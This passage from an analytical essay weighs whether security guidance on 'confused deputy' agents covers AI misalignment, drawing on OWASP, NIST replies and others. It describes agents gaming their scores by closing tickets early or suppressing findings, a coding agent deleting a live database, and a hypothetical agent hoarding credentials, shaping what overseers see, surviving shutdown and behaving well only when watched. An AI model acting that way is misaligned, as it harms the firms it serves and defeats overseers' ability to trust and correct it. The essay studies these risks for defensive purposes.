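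Aikido lists four remedies for Identity and Privilege Abuse: short-lived credentials, permissions limited to the task, a separate identity for each agent and a policy check on every action. None of them addresses the agent's objective, though limited permissions and policy checks would also restrain a misaligned agent. A separate identity would show which agent made a payment but wouldn't stop an agent that was allowed to make it.

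*OWASP ASI10 Rogue Agents*, a blog post by the security firm Zealynx, gives examples of rogue agents that such remedies can miss. A customer-support agent is scored on how many tickets it resolves, so it closes them after giving partial answers. A security agent is scored on how quickly its company fixes problems, so it suppresses ambiguous findings that would slow the average. Closing tickets and judging findings are these agents' jobs, so both can do this using only permissions they should have. To prevent it, their owners would have to change the scoring or check the work.

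Zealynx points out that a rogue agent in OWASP's sense needn't be malicious and may be doing exactly what its incentives encourage. This makes the entry easier for a sceptic to accept, but also very broad. Sotiropoulos and colleagues' own example is the "Replit meltdown" of 2025, in which a coding agent deleted a customer's live database. The deletion was a serious failure, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent had an objective of its own.

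OWASP gave misalignment less attention in its press release (OWASP, 2025) than in the list. It highlighted behaviour hijacking, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse, and presented them as ways for attackers to subvert an agent.

### A reason for security staff to prepare

People who think the concept helps can point out that security teams have dealt for years with programs that hold too much authority. If someone describes the invoice agent as another such program, the team has a reason to cut its permissions, require approval for payments and protect the logs. Tight limits on authority work whatever causes the agent to misuse it, so the team will also have prepared for an agent that acts against the firm.

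The six agencies favour this general approach, although they don't make the argument about the confused deputy specifically. They advise organisations to manage AI risks within their existing security frameworks, because "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". Organisations can then apply principles they already trust instead of waiting for a new discipline to mature.

One of the replies to NIST shows that the same precautions can address both problems. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) recommend regular human review of an agent's actions, and explicit approval for risky ones, to catch "misalignment or compromise before consequences compound". They also want developers to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can look for signs of either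 problem. They argue that organisations now have to trust an agent's judgement as well as its execution. That is a concern about the model itself, although most of their precautions apply outside it.

Precautions that guard against both attackers and misalignment can still lead to a wrong diagnosis. Hayum and colleagues suggest generating several possible outputs before the agent acts, and treating it as evidence that someone has compromised the agent if all the outputs look suspicious. A misaligned agent could produce the same pattern without an attacker, and the firm would then waste time looking for one.

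The documents offer little evidence that the confused deputy concept brings misalignment into security guidance. NIST included misalignment without using the concept. The six agencies and OWASP use it, but they introduce misalignment separately, with terms from AI research such as "specification gaming". The concept's more modest contribution is to support precautions that also restrain misaligned agents, including at firms whose security staff never read the pages on deception.

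### Misalignment as a permissions fault

The opposing worry is that a security team will fix the permissions and consider the problem solved. If the team sees the misaligned invoice agent as just a deputy with too much authority, it can blame the firm for giving the agent the payment tool without asking why the agent sought computing time. The firm may then use the same model for a job where it can do harm without special permission, such as advising staff on which bills to approve.

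Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI, comes close to this objection in his *NIST RFI Response* (2026). He describes a "synthetic insider threat", an agent that uses its legitimate access to pursue misaligned objectives. It can gather data, credentials and influence through steps that are each permitted. He argues that tests for prompt injection will miss this because, by definition, the agent does nothing unauthorised. He mentions "confused-deputy attacks" only when discussing the protocols that link agents to tools and to each other, and there he means attackers using legitimate credentials for their own ends.

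Mallah therefore recommends watching an agent covertly over time, in realistic conditions, to see whether it collects more data or credentials than its tasks require, shapes what its overseers see, or tries to leave something behind that would survive a shutdown. For the most capable systems, evaluators should also compare behaviour with and without monitoring. A permissions check could show at most that the agent was able to do these things.

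The replies to NIST also show how easily a discussion of security can overlook the agent's own objectives. For workplaces where every input comes from a trusted source, Hayum and colleagues list the remaining dangers as careless staff, malicious staff, online searches and the spread of a compromise through shared memory. They leave out misaligned agents, which would also be dangerous there, although they discuss misalignment elsewhere. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) compares the corruption of agents to "reflexive control", a Cold War tactic of tricking a target into harming its own interests while it believes it is serving them. The comparison suits a hijacked agent well, but it assumes that the target meant to do the right thing.

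However, Mallah's reply also shows why guidance tends to return to permissions. He lists the detection of "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well only while it thinks someone is evaluating it, as an open technical problem, but says evaluators can't treat a result as valid unless they have controlled for it. Applied strictly, that standard would rule out most current evaluations, so he asks for "good faith efforts". An agency can tell every firm to shorten the life of its credentials, and an auditor can check whether it did, but neither can yet do much to verify that a model's objectives are sound.

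Mallah's technical recommendations begin with permissions. He wants people to grant them for defined actions and a limited time, and agents shouldn't be able to transfer them. He wants the main controls to be ordinary software outside the model, because an agent can't deceive software that doesn't reason. He ends by telling NIST which standards to work on first: reliable shutdown and containment, then ways to reverse actions, then ways for agents to prove their identity. A developer could build all of these without knowing anything about a model's objectives. Even his account of misalignment includes something familiar that security staff can count, because he regards the growth of an agent's credentials as a warning sign in itself.

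The worry about permissions is therefore strongest where a firm treats a limit on permissions as an explanation of why its agent misbehaved. Limiting authority is sound advice for both confused deputies and misaligned agents, and a firm that buys its agent can't retrain the model. The six agencies address their advice on testing for specification gaming mainly to developers and vendors, who can act on the results, but suggest that operators also consult it when choosing an agent. The firm with the invoice agent could start by asking the seller what the model did in those tests, and whether it behaved the same way when nothing indicated that it was being watched.
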